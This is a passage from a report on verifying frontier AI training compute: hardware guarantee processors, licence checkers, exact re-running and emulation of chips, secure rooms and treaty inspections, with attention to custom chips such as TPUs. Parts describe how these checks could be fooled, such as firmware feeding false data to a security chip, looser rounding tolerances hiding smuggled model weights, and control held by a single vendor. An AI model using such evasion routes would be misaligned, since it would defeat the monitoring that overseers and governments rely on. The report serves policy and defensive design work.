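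However, new training methods need less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. The limit would also suit TPUs poorly, because Google would have to give up its very large linked systems and let inspectors check that it had done so.

### Verification hardware around the chip

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, combine several of these ideas in a device attached to the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a small "guarantee processor" monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip and signs statements about them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone opens it, the device erases its keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

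Thousands of guarantee processors in different servers could combine their records to add up the operations in a training run, then sign a statement that the total was below 10²⁶ without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. They could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a run above an agreed size.

The parties would have to trust the guarantee processor, its enclosure and the factories that made them. The researchers want the design to be open source so that every party can inspect it. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which the processor controls the accelerator's network connection, so the auditor does not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

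Their rough guess at an acceptable price is an extra 1% to 2% in normal conditions, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong political support. For a $10 billion cluster, that is $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion respectively.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then stay useful for leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. Ansari's review in April 2026 still rated the devices as needing research and development, so that date looks out of reach.

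Engineers could add parts of the system sooner. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them to find faults. Another proposal would put thousands of tiny licence checkers across the chip, and the chip would stop working unless an authority kept renewing its permission. With 10,000 checkers of 40,000 transistors each, they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's data centres, so Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several governments.

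### Re-running work from a custom chip

Sampling works best when the auditor can repeat a calculation exactly. Xia and colleagues did this only with the same type of accelerator and software as the original run. If a developer trained on Nvidia GPUs, the auditor can buy the same GPU model from a reseller and keep it in a locked room. If it trained on TPUs, the auditor has to rent or buy them from Google, which would know who was asking and could alter the machines beforehand. The auditor would also need every version of the compiler that the developer used.

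A re-run on the provider's own chips and compiler would repeat any harmful change that the chips or compiler made to the original run, just as it would repeat compiler faults. The auditor can at least keep the replay machine from copying the expected answer by loading only the starting checkpoint and the data onto it and comparing the results on a different computer.

With software that imitates the chip, an outsider would not need to own one. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary processor to reproduce the exact results of matrix multiplication on three generations of Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia does not publish every detail of how its chips do this calculation, so they fed the chips carefully chosen numbers and worked out the order of additions and the rounding from the results. They tested only Nvidia chips. Researchers could try the same approach on Trainium, because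 the Neuron Kernel Interface gives customers access to its instructions, but they would have to repeat the work for each new chip.

Otherwise, the auditor has to use another kind of chip and set a wider tolerance for rounding differences, which makes cheating easier. If the wider tolerance let a developer hide 0.2 bits in each token instead of 0.1, the stolen model in the earlier example would take 1.2 days to smuggle out.

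A developer could also plan for auditing from the start. *Open-1B* (2026) describes a language model trained with 8-bit whole numbers, which avoid the rounding differences between chips. Anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary processor, an Apple chip or an Nvidia GPU and get exactly the same result. The core calculations ran several times slower than usual, which is partly why the team used less than a tenth as much text as for a comparable open model. The model scored worse on standard tests. A company competing to build the best model would probably not train this way unless a law or treaty required it.

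### Does proprietary silicon make verification harder?

Many of these proposals use Nvidia hardware as their example, so a regulator has to know which ones would work for a TPU or a Trainium chip.

| Method | What ties it to Nvidia | On a custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signed job records | Most examples use the H100's keys and attestation | Possible if the provider adds similar reports |
| Exact re-running | Xia and colleagues tested only Nvidia GPUs | Possible with the same chips and software versions |
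| Imitating the chip in software | Badash and colleagues' tests use Nvidia's instructions | Researchers would have to study each chip first |
| Re-running in a protected processor | Jin and colleagues' recording software uses CUDA | Possible with new recording software and a wider tolerance |
| Whole-number training | Nothing | Should work on any chip with exact 8-bit arithmetic |
| Fingerprinting outside traffic | Nothing | Works unchanged, but checking the data still means re-running it |
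| Watching links between chips | The equipment has to fit the links | Needs details of the provider's links |
| Guarantee processor | The estimated timetable uses Nvidia's chip generations | Possible, probably with the provider's help |

Custom chips clearly make exact re-running harder. They also make compute accounting harder, because fewer outsiders know how fast the chips should be. They make little difference to a device placed on the cluster's outside connections. Nvidia's chips aren't open either, since Badash and colleagues had to work out by experiment how the chips do arithmetic, but researchers can buy them.

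The best counterargument is that one company controls the whole custom stack. A cloud provider that wants signed job records from an Nvidia GPU has to persuade Nvidia to provide them. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and network cards, so either could add a guarantee processor without waiting for a supplier. Some TPUs already contain Caliptra, one of the two open designs that the flexHEG researchers recommend as a starting point.

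Google might not add a reporting feature, because one that helps regulators earns it nothing unless the law requires it. If it did, Google would also write the firmware, hold the keys and decide what counted as an operation. Custom chips could bring reporting features sooner, but the reports would therefore be weaker evidence unless someone outside the company controlled part of the system.

### Rivals, separate security chips and secure rooms

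Rival companies have the skills to check each other's chips, as Google's work on Intel's and AMD's processors showed. Anthropic could compare TPUs, Trainium and GPUs better than almost anyone. But a rival that inspects a TPU also learns how Google builds it. It might exaggerate what it finds, or go easy on Google because it expects Google to inspect its chips in return.

Rivals could instead share control without seeing the design. Each could supply half of the random number that selects the segments to re-run, so the company under inspection could not influence the selection. A guarantee processor could reject any update not signed by several companies or governments. That would provide the independent signer that a rented custom chip lacks, at least for the verification hardware.

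A separate security chip from another company would help in a similar way. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that all sides have examined, with inspectors taking random samples apart to check that nobody has added anything. But like early versions of Caliptra, such a chip can sign a false record if the accelerator's firmware controls what data the chip receives. The chip is much more useful if it sits on the only path between the accelerator and the network.

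Secure rooms are meant to keep the developer's data secret. In Baker and colleagues' arrangement, the auditor supplies and guards the computers, while the developer controls the space around them and checks everything that leaves. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. The developer can release the results without much risk, because a pass or fail for each of 300 segments is only 300 bits, while a model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits.

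With custom chips, the auditor can't supply the computers, because the developer or its cloud provider makes them. Inspectors could choose TPUs at random from the racks of an outside buyer such as Oracle, which would make it hard for Google to prepare special ones. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using matching hardware without trusting it, and monitoring everything that goes in and out of it with the same kind of device they designed for the data centre. A secure room in China would also need an American export licence for its TPUs.

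### Checks between governments

The United States and China have no agreement that would use any of these verification methods. In September 2026, the two governments discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of AI risks.

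The history of arms control suggests that the amount of checking will be a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. An AI treaty would need a similar bargain over how many segments of a run to check. Checking 100 segments would give a 63% chance of catching a run with 1% of its segments falsified, and checking 300 would raise that to 95%, but each additional segment would expose another checkpoint to a possible leak.

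Treaties also have to define which chips they cover. A treaty that listed Nvidia's products by name would leave out TPUs and Trainium, while one based on total processing performance would include them. Each new custom chip would still need its own arrangements for re-running workloads.

Ansari rates on-site inspections as usable today, and Baker and colleagues say the same of interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. These methods work on any chip, but whether they catch cheating depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Training a large secret model would probably involve many people, while changing a custom chip's firmware could involve only a few, all working for the same company.
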